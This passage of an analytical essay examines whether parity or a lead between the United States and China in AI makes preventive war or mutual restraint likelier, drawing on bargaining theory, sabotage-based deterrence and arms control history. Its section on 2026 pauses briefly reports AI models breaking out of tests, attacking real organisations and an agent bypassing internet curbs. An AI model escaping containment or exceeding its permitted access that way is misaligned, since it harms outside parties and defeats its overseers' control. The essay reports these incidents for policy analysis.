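| Equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

Every war in the table happened during an overtaking, but half of the overtakings were peaceful. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the study covers only four wars (the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars) and can count a world war once for each pair of states that fought in it.

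Later tests gave the theory partial support. Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama (1988) used a broader measure of power and again found that overtaking was associated with war. Woosang Kim (1991) included the help each side could expect from its allies and found that equality was still associated with war, but overtaking no longer was. Stuart Bremer (1992) compared all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and found war less likely when one was overwhelmingly stronger. But J. David Singer, Bremer and John Stuckey (1972) had found that when power was concentrated among a few states, the great powers fought more in the nineteenth century and less in the twentieth. Overall, a large imbalance between two states seems safer than parity, but not reliably so.

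Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) contains the best-known count. It lists 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Allison called the pattern Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a growing Athens.

Twelve wars in 16 cases do not imply a 75% chance of war between the United States and China. Critics object to the choice of cases, and in several the rivals were not close to parity in Organski and Kugler's sense. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, its economy was less than a quarter the size of America's. Only two of the 16 cases, the Cold War and the rise of a reunited Germany within Europe, belong to the nuclear age, and neither led to war between the rivals.

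Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino objected to the theory itself in *Lost in Transition* (2009). They reviewed great-power politics since the seventeenth century and concluded that power transitions were rare and resulted from wars more often than they caused them. The Soviet Union, for instance, overtook Germany by defeating it. Another weakness of the theory is that historians usually judge whether a challenger was dissatisfied after they know whether it fought.

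Even the date of a power transition depends on how power is measured. China's output is well above America's when adjusted for China's lower prices, but only about two thirds of it at market exchange rates. AI would make relative power even harder to measure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the October 2026 paper by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, notes that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. One side might also have secretly broken into the other's computers, so both could enter a confrontation expecting to win.

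### The commitment problem

Neither theory fully explains why two states would fight when they could make a deal. War destroys lives and wealth, so some division of what they dispute should leave both better off than fighting would, and a weak state can accept a small share. In the bargaining model of Robert Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), war is least likely when each state's share of the benefits matches its share of power, whether or not power is equal.

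James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the commitment problem as one reason such deals can fail. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its strength later, but nothing forces it to keep the promise, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Powell developed this logic of preventive attack further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

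In the simplest version, let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war today and p₂ its chance after the shift. War would cost the declining state x and the rising state y, both as shares of the stake. If the declining state fights now, it can expect

1 − p₁ − x

If it waits, the rising state will insist on at least p₂ − y, which it could then get by fighting. The declining state can keep at most

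1 − p₂ + y

Fighting now is better, and no bargain holds, if

p₂ − p₁ > x + y

The shift in the odds of victory must therefore exceed the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 50% to 80%, and fighting would inflict equal losses on each state.

| | Combined costs of 20% | Combined costs of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Declining state's expected share if it fights now | 40% | 30% |
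| Most it can keep if it waits | 30% | 40% |
| Result | War | Peace |

Enough time before the shift can prevent the war in the left-hand column, because the rising state could let its rival enjoy the whole stake until then. If a tenth of the stake's total value comes in that period, waiting is worth 37% of the total to the declining state, less than the 40% it expects from war. If a fifth comes in that period, waiting is worth 44%, and the declining state no longer has a reason to fight. This is why Powell emphasised shifts that are both large and rapid. A takeoff lasting months would leave little time for such concessions.

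Parity is not a term in the inequality, so a shift from 20% to 50% is just as dangerous as one from 50% to 80%, even though only the second starts at parity. In Organski's theory the challenger usually starts the war, but in this model the declining state does. In 1914, for example, the head of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, wanted war soon because he expected Russia's rearmament to be complete by about 1917.

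Parity may still matter, because a change in strength affects the odds of victory most when the two sides are equal. Suppose a state's chance of victory equals its share of the two sides' combined power. A state that doubles its power at parity raises its chance from 50% to 67%, whereas a state with a tenth of its rival's power raises its chance only from 9% to 17%. This could explain why wars cluster around parity even if they are caused by shifts in power rather than by parity itself.

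### Shifts that a rival cannot observe

States can usually choose whether to build up their power, and they can stop if they expect an attack. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added this choice to the model in *Known Unknowns* (2014). If a rival can see a build-up and would attack to stop it, the state does not begin, so the balance of power does not shift and there is no war. If the rival cannot see it, the state may be tempted to build in secret, and the rival may attack on suspicion alone. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, over weapons programmes that no longer existed.

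In the earlier example with combined costs of 20%, a state that suspects a hidden build-up should attack only if it thinks the build-up is more than 67% likely, assuming it can otherwise keep the best terms available. If the build-up would make the rival certain to win, the threshold drops to 40%. A state might therefore attack on weaker evidence when it expects the build-up to give its rival a more decisive advantage.

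### What a near-tie changes

If two states cross the automation threshold together and advance at the same pace, their odds of defeating each other barely change. Neither then has much reason to launch a preventive attack, even if both become enormously more powerful. But neither can be sure beforehand that they will tie.

Suppose two states would have even odds in a war today, but whichever crosses the threshold first will then have a 90% chance of winning. If both correctly believe that they are equally likely to cross first, the expected odds remain even. But if each is 80% sure that the other will cross first, each expects the other's chance of winning to rise to 74%. That 24-point shift is enough for war if the two states' combined losses from fighting would be 20% of the value at stake.

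Each state knows about its own failed training runs but must guess at the other's. Both could therefore easily believe they are behind, though both can't be right, much as American officials once imagined a missile gap. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state racing to superintelligence risks a major war unless its rivals do not understand what is at stake, cannot see the project, or think they can win the race themselves. The last condition requires a close race. Two overconfident governments would then be less likely to attack than two that feared they were behind, at least until one found out that it was losing.

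The calculation also assumes that a chance of dominating the world fully makes up for an equal chance of being dominated. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care most about survival, and such a state would fear even a race it had an even chance of winning. It would have to weigh that fear against the risk that its own attack could lead to nuclear war.

A tie that begins peacefully could become more dangerous later. If progress keeps accelerating, even a follower that stays just two months behind will fall further behind in capability. A follower that understood this would want to act early, when the leader's advantage was hardest to detect.

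The risk of war also depends on other nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A tie between the United States and China would not reassure such a country, because both would be pulling ahead of it.

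### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose using the threat of preventive attack to promote stability. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival project that seems about to produce superintelligence. If every state knows this, none should make a bid for dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other.

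The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state might begin by spying and then covertly damage a data centre's power supply or cooling. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks and finally bomb the facility. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on how this escalation would work, keep data centres away from cities and allow inspections. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds model poisoning, or corrupting a rival's AI during its development, to the methods of sabotage. It also suggests that threats of sabotage could arise by default, even if nobody plans for them.

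Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage that would make a rival's project fail. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that retaliation would be unreliable and that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, because a government that expects its project to fail has less reason to pay for it, whoever the saboteur is.

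But failure may not be much of a punishment. Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues point out that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening a project against attack would take money and time and reveal the state's intentions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if hardening made projects resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike.

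In Debs and Monteiro's terms, MAIM is meant to create the peaceful case, in which neither side begins a build-up because the other would see it and be certain to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise concludes that stability requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to sabotage it. It is doubtful that either condition would hold for AI.

### Whether a rival could see the progress

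A state can see much of its rival's AI hardware. A large data centre gives off heat, draws hundreds of megawatts and takes many months to build, so satellites can find it. Better algorithms leave no such trace, so they could speed up a state's AI progress inside data centres that its rival has monitored for years.

Spies could fill some of the gap. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American AI closely and doubts that American companies are secure enough to prevent it. But even with access inside Anthropic, METR could not say exactly how much AI had sped up the company's research. A foreign agency with stolen documents would face the same uncertainty, and would also not know whether the documents were genuine.

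Even good information helps only if it shows that the rival has crossed some agreed line. *Superintelligence Strategy* puts the line at fully autonomous AI research, which is close to the automation threshold. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by one of the RAND critics, argues that there is no obvious point at which to attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war. David Abecassis objected that the step from automated research to superintelligence might take days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier line if necessary.

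They also argue that red lines can be vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has tested them by taking down the power grid. The comparison is weak in one respect, because everyone would know if the grid failed, while a breach of a red line on AI might be harder to detect. A state can deter an act without defining it precisely, but only if it can tell that the act has occurred.

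A government must also believe that what it sees is dangerous. IAPS notes that influential people in China are more likely than those in America to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. The newsletter Import AI concludes from a RAND study of preventive attack that the danger is greatest if leaders believe in powerful AI, so experts who convince governments of its importance may make war more likely.

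### Whether sabotage would work

Hendrycks and Khoja list weaknesses that a saboteur could exploit. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* counters that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

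Attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that sabotage usually delays a programme rather than ending it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, probably destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret weapons programme. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons when it was attacked. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first nuclear test in 1964 but decided against it.

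A short delay from sabotage could matter far more in a close AI race. If China's best developer were two months behind America's, sabotage that stopped the American leader for three months would put China a month ahead. The same operation would achieve little if the gap were two years. A near-tie therefore makes modest sabotage more tempting and gives the victim an equally good reason to respond in kind.

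A near-tie between American companies has the opposite effect. Suppose three of them expect to cross within a month of each other, and China expects to cross a month after the last. If China stopped only the leader, the other two would still cross before it did. It would have to delay all three, probably at several sites each. Merging the companies into one national project, as some people in Washington have proposed, might improve security, but it would also give a saboteur a single target.

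Doubts about effectiveness weaken the case for attacking. If an attack has a 50% chance of preventing a 30-point shift, it is worth only 15 points on average, which is too little to justify combined losses of 20%. Perhaps for this reason, estimates of the danger vary widely. Hendrycks and colleagues treat sabotage as close to the natural response to a bid for superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash are much more sceptical in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. That working paper and a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examine which variables would create pressure to attack instead of assuming that a shift in power is enough.

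*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons for and against expecting war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and either country might take that risk if its rival's AI were clearly in an intelligence explosion. Clear evidence about a rival's AI would prevent mistaken attacks, but it could also persuade a cautious government that it had to act.

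A war might also begin over Taiwan, where much of the world's advanced chips are made. China already has limited access to the best ones, so it would lose less than the United States if the factories closed. But because existing chips would keep working, a blockade would make more sense well before the automation threshold, when future chip supply still mattered most.

### Whether nuclear weapons cap the gains

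Fearon, whose theory explains why a state might attack a rising rival, does not think that AI gives states a good reason to do so. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even superhuman AI would be unlikely to let a state take much territory from a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, AI would only slightly change the odds that matter most, those of taking territory, and so would give states little reason for a preventive attack.

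North Korea is his main example. It has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally, but North Korea's nuclear weapons now make an invasion far too dangerous. Enormous economic growth from AI would not change this, because the weaker country could still destroy some of the stronger one's cities without first defeating its army.

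Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of catastrophe. The side that cares more may win even if it is weaker. A country whose survival is at stake would usually care more than one that wants to expand its power.

AI could end this protection only by making a first strike or a missile defence almost perfect. Fearon doubts that it could, because a first strike would require an enormous number of things to go right at once, and nobody could rehearse it. A general could choose his plan by tossing a coin in private, and an AI with no information about the toss could not predict the result. If missile defences became very good, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. Armies would also need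 time to learn how to use any new weapons.

The point about rehearsal is strong, because even a 95% chance of success would leave a 5% chance of losing cities. The smuggled bombs are less reassuring, because a country that expected them might panic during a crisis and attack first. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could manipulate or extort a country's leaders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to imagine. It adds that a weak state losing ground might let a machine make launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

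Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish between a "strategic monopoly", in which the leader overcomes its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and "subnuclear dominance", in which the leader has a great advantage in everything short of nuclear war. Fearon's argument is mainly against the monopoly. A state with subnuclear dominance might still be able to cripple a rival's economy through cyberattacks or win a limited war at sea. These threats are less serious than conquest, but they might be enough to make the rival try sabotage.

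Nuclear weapons also increase the expected losses from a preventive attack. Both sides would lose more in an all-out nuclear war than almost any stake is worth, so no shift could justify starting one deliberately. But Katzke and Futerman think a state might hope to keep an attack on data centres limited. Suppose such an attack would certainly work, but the two sides would lose 5% of the stake and face a 5% chance of a nuclear war in which they would lose three times the stake. The expected loss is then 20% of the stake, so a 30-point shift would justify the attack. If the chance of nuclear war is 10%, the expected loss is 35% and the same shift no longer justifies it. Governments would have to make this judgement without experience of a comparable attack.

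They might also have to make it quickly. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop ideas about deterrence, military contacts and measures to build confidence. AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months.

Making it less disastrous to come second could reduce the danger. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever military uses of AI its adversaries develop, rather than stake everything on winning the race or try to slow it down. In the simple model, this approach reduces the expected shift, because a country that can withstand a rival's temporary lead loses less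 by waiting. If China did the same, each country would have less reason to attack the other.

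## Whether parity makes mutual restraint easier

Rivals that fear each other's AI can also slow down together, and parity might make this easier. A country that can't count on winning has more to gain from ending the race, and if its rival cheats, it can start racing again without being hopelessly behind. Equal rivals can accept equal limits, which a government can defend at home more easily than limits that keep its country in second place.

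The opposing view is that restraint requires a clear leader, because a country that is two years ahead can stop for six months without losing its lead, but one that is only two weeks ahead can't.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

People who think a race is inevitable usually picture a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from this game and change three of its payoffs. They cut the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing raises the risk of disaster and leaves less time for safety research. They cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. They raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate can reduce the dangers of AI together.

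The result is a stag hunt, a game named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, so each joins only if he expects the others to. Katzke and Futerman describe the same kind of game with different numbers.

| What the two countries do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) | Stag hunt (Katzke and Futerman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 5 each | 10 each |
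| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will hold back. In a stag hunt, it does better by holding back if its rival is sufficiently likely to do the same. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs give holding back an expected value of 5q and racing 3q + (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above one third. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, q only has to be above one ninth. Neither threshold is an estimate, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters. The main disagreement is over that order, and a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will still see a prisoner's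 dilemma.

Both games give the two countries the same payoffs, which amounts to assuming rough parity. Suppose one country was so far ahead that it expected 4 from racing, whatever its rival did. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's other payoffs unchanged, it would hold back only if it was more than 80% sure that its rival would too. But a lead also makes it less dangerous to hold back alone. If doing so was worth 2 to the leader instead of 0, the threshold would fall to 67%. A lead therefore makes both racing and holding back more attractive, and the net effect depends on the size of each change.

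Retaliation can support restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, if the countries play it repeatedly and each would respond to cheating by racing from then on. With the payoffs in the table, a country that cheats gains 1 point immediately (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 point in every later period (2 instead of 3). It has no incentive to cheat if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one. A leader that expected 2.8 from a mutual race would lose only 0.2 points in each later period, so it would have to value the next period at least 83% as much as the present one.

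Parity makes retaliation a better deterrent in this calculation because both sides suffer when the agreement breaks down. However, the calculation also assumes many later periods. If a country that cheated during a takeoff could get decisively ahead before its rival noticed, the rival would have no chance to retaliate.

### How the size of the gap affects a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each either race or pause, and varies the gap between them. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 1 and, in the harshest version, the loser gets 0. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, in which case both countries lose C. C can be greater than 1, so a disaster can be worse than winning is good.

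If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. Racing alone helps as much as an extra 0.15 of capability. With σ at 0.1, a country level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing while the rival pauses.

A mutual pause is stable if neither country would gain by breaking it. The follower is the one more tempted to do so, and it keeps to the pause if

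C ≥ (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) · P / 0.15 − 1

The next table applies this condition and a similar one for the leader.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Leader's chance of winning if both pause | A mutual pause is stable if C is at least | A mutual pause is the only stable outcome if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Parity allows a mutual pause at the lowest cost of disaster (C), but it also leaves the most room for mistrust. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, two equal countries may both pause or both race, and neither gains by changing course alone. With a gap of 0.2, the follower needs a stronger reason to pause because it will probably lose if it does. But once C reaches 3.6, the leader would pause even if the follower raced, and the follower would then prefer to pause too.

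Roussel and colleagues write that the world in which both countries race is "dominant at near-parity", but their equations imply that a moderate gap can be worse for restraint than a tie. At exact parity, a race is the only stable outcome while C is below 1.6. With a gap of 0.1, it is the only stable outcome until C reaches 2.8.

A pause is much easier to sustain when losing the race is less damaging. If a country that lost the race safely still got 30% of the winner's payoff, the minimum C for a stable pause at parity would drop from 1.6 to 0.8. This favours agreements that share the benefits of AI.

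The model has only one round, so it leaves out retaliation and inspections. C is also the cost as the two governments perceive it. Roussel and colleagues argue that it is rising, and cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls and international summits since 2023. Most of that evidence concerns researchers and the Western public, and it is little help in judging how the Chinese leadership would weigh a disaster against a defeat.

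### The case for a commanding lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States should avoid a near-tie with China and describes two possible futures. In one, stricter export controls, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI give democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, Chinese developers keep obtaining American chips and copying American models until they catch up or move ahead.

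Anthropic wants to avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race" between the United States and China. It expects close competition to push companies in both countries to release models without prudent safety measures, and to make governments reluctant to regulate. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks these talks are most likely to be productive if the United States has a large lead.

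There is a reasonable argument that a clear lead makes mutual restraint easier than parity does, because the country behind has more to gain from an agreement and the country ahead can make concessions without being overtaken. But the leader may see no need to make any. Anthropic wants the lead partly so that democracies can get favourable terms, and terms that favour one side are harder for the other to accept. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in arguing that a lead helps, since it competes with the Chinese developers that its proposals would slow down.

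If takeoff lasted 17 months, a rival 24 months behind would not cross the automation threshold until takeoff was over. If China were that rival, it might well want an agreement, but it would also have a strong reason to attack before the shift in power was complete.

The better argument for a lead is that it makes cheating less dangerous. Suppose an agreement holds both countries where they are, and China runs a secret project that gains it two months of progress. That puts China ahead if the United States led by one month, but leaves the United States 16 months ahead if it led by 18. Near parity, a small violation can decide the race, so a government has to react to weak evidence because waiting for better evidence is too risky. A government with a large lead can investigate first.

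But the lead protects only the country that has it. If the leader cheated, the follower would fall even further behind and be less able to respond. The leader is therefore more willing to sign an agreement that is hard to verify than it would be at parity, while the follower would need better inspections.

### Arms control under monopoly, unequal ratios and near parity

The United States offered to give up nuclear weapons when it was the only country that had them. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a United Nations commission, proposed that an international authority control every dangerous stage of atomic energy. The authority would inspect all countries, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

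The Soviet Union wanted to destroy the existing bombs first and arrange controls later. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States kept its bombs. Even afterwards, only the Americans would have known how to build them. When the commission voted in December, the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan never took effect.

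The American monopoly made the plan look unfair, but Stalin was also determined to have a bomb, and his government would probably have rejected foreign inspectors even if the two countries had been equal.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that rivals can agree on unequal limits. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan had asked for 70% of the American total and settled for 60%. American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegates' instructions and knew that the delegates would give way.

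Japan had good reasons to accept a smaller fleet. The United States could easily have outbuilt it, and naval spending already took up a large part of the Japanese budget. In return, the Americans and British promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific. Their fleets were spread over several oceans, so the balance was much closer near home, where Japan most feared an attack and could expect to hold its own.

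The limits on battleships lasted until the end of 1936. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio from the beginning, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, after the other powers refused to grant it equality. Meanwhile the navies competed in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Unequal limits can therefore hold for more than a decade, but the weaker side resents them, and its resentment grows as it becomes stronger.

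Nuclear arms control began before parity. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, although the Americans had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviets. The ban did little to weaken either side, since both could continue testing underground.

Limits on the main weapons came later. In 1967 the Soviet Union was still well behind in long-range missiles and did not agree to American proposals for limits. The Soviet Union had nearly caught up by November 1969, when the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began. The first agreements, signed in 1972, restricted missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union kept about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054, but the Americans had more bombers and better missiles.

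Equal limits mattered in domestic politics. The US Senate objected to the lower American number and insisted that future treaties not leave the United States with fewer weapons. SALT II, signed in 1979, set the same overall limit for both sides. The Senate never approved it, partly because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, but both governments largely kept to its terms for several years.

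SALT was also weakest where the rivals were furthest apart. The United States was about five years ahead in multiple-warhead missiles, and the 1972 agreement limited launchers but not warheads, so the Americans could keep adding warheads. The Soviets later did the same with larger missiles, which American planners came to see as a threat to American missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the agreement, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

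An AI agreement could fail even if the countries are at parity in what it limits, because one of them could race in something else. For example, two countries might agree to limit chips or the size of training runs, where they can compare their positions, while the one with better automated researchers keeps those researchers out of the agreement.

### What inspectors would learn

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control agreements is the inspection they require. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help a rival plan an attack. A state that allows enough access to earn its rival's trust may therefore be less safe than it would be with no agreement.

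Iraq is one of the paper's cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched the country for banned weapons. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on the units that protected Saddam Hussein, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of those units' buildings. Iraq's fear that inspections would expose it to attack therefore had some basis, even if it was also an excuse for hiding weapons.

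The SALT agreements avoided the problem because satellites could already count missile silos. Each side learned little that it couldn't have found out anyway, and knowing how many submarines the other had didn't make them easy to find. Similarly, the 1963 test ban covered tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections a ban on them would need.

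Satellites can find AI data centres, as they can missile silos, and counting the chips inside would reveal little more of military value. But a count would not show whether the chips were answering customers' questions or running automated AI research. To find out, inspectors might have to see the programs, which might include the leading developer's most valuable secrets.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that countries could solve this problem. They cite Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control is easier when a technology's military uses are easy to tell from its civilian ones and the technology is not already used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman think AI in general meets neither condition, but a project to build superintelligence might meet both, since it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would be using its product yet.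 Countries could also keep the chips that train such systems away from those that run military AI.

That separation looks less clear at the automation threshold, where a company could use the same chips and much the same model both to write software for customers and to design its next model. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would also become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power.

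Imperfect inspections can be good enough in a stag hunt. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to cheat or comply, and inspectors would catch 80% of cheats without raising false alarms. If the inspectors find nothing, the government can be 83% confident that its rival is complying. That is well above the one-third confidence needed for restraint under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, and just above the 80% that a strong leader might require. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, better inspections would not help unless they led to punishment.

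Parity should make inspections somewhat easier to accept, because two countries with similar AI have less to learn from each other. A leader that admitted inspectors could lose its lead if they passed on what they learned. That risk may make a proposal that limits only hardware easier to agree on than one that also covers research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes covering both. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, track chips to verify those limits, and restrict dangerous research.

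### The pauses and pledges of 2026

American AI companies provide some evidence about restraint in a close race, because their leading public models have recently been about two months apart. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If every company adopted that rule, none would pause in a near-tie.

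OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused some work that summer, after their models had broken out of tests and attacked real organisations. OpenAI stopped one type of reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

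Neither pause was part of an agreement. Each company paused to deal with failures of its own systems, which is easier to justify to investors than pausing because a rival has promised to do the same. The pauses were also short and covered only part of the companies' work, so they are weak evidence that a close race encourages restraint.

In late September OpenAI went further and paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Google still announced its new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. By 17 November OpenAI was again offering outside users a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

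One pledge did prompt a matching one from a rival. On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. Musk wrote that Amodei was right. A few days later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

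OpenAI matched the step that sets a company back least in a race, because evaluators need not slow anything down. Coordinating on speed would be a bigger sacrifice, and neither company could do it alone. Evaluators could make that coordination possible later by giving each company a reason to believe what the others say about their progress. But Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence to avoid helping competitors, which is an example of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, with trade secrets in place of military ones.

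The American government could impose the same limits on all these companies, but so far it has not. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes the accord as self-policing. The accord is not legally enforceable. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but none of these limits the speed of development. A few days earlier, President Trump had said that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

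The United States and China have agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. Washington announced both on 25 September after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The two governments use different names for the dialogue, which the Chinese statement calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". It does not commit either government to any limits.

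These talks do little to settle whether parity or a lead is better for restraint. The best Chinese models were probably several months behind when the talks began, which is neither a tie nor the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic recommends. American chip policy is still aimed at a larger lead.

### AI 2040 and an enforced tie

The most detailed plan for restraint is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It describes what the group thinks governments should do, not what the group expects them to do. In its scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

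Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, explains how the deal would work. The two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can make. They would then track down existing chips through sales records and searches for large data centres, and move them to sites that both sides could inspect. By the plan's estimates, they would find 98.5% of existing chips, and a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than ten years to produce an intelligence explosion.

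The countries would also set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems about as good as the best human experts and spend years using those systems for alignment research. Existing companies could keep training and selling models below the ceiling.

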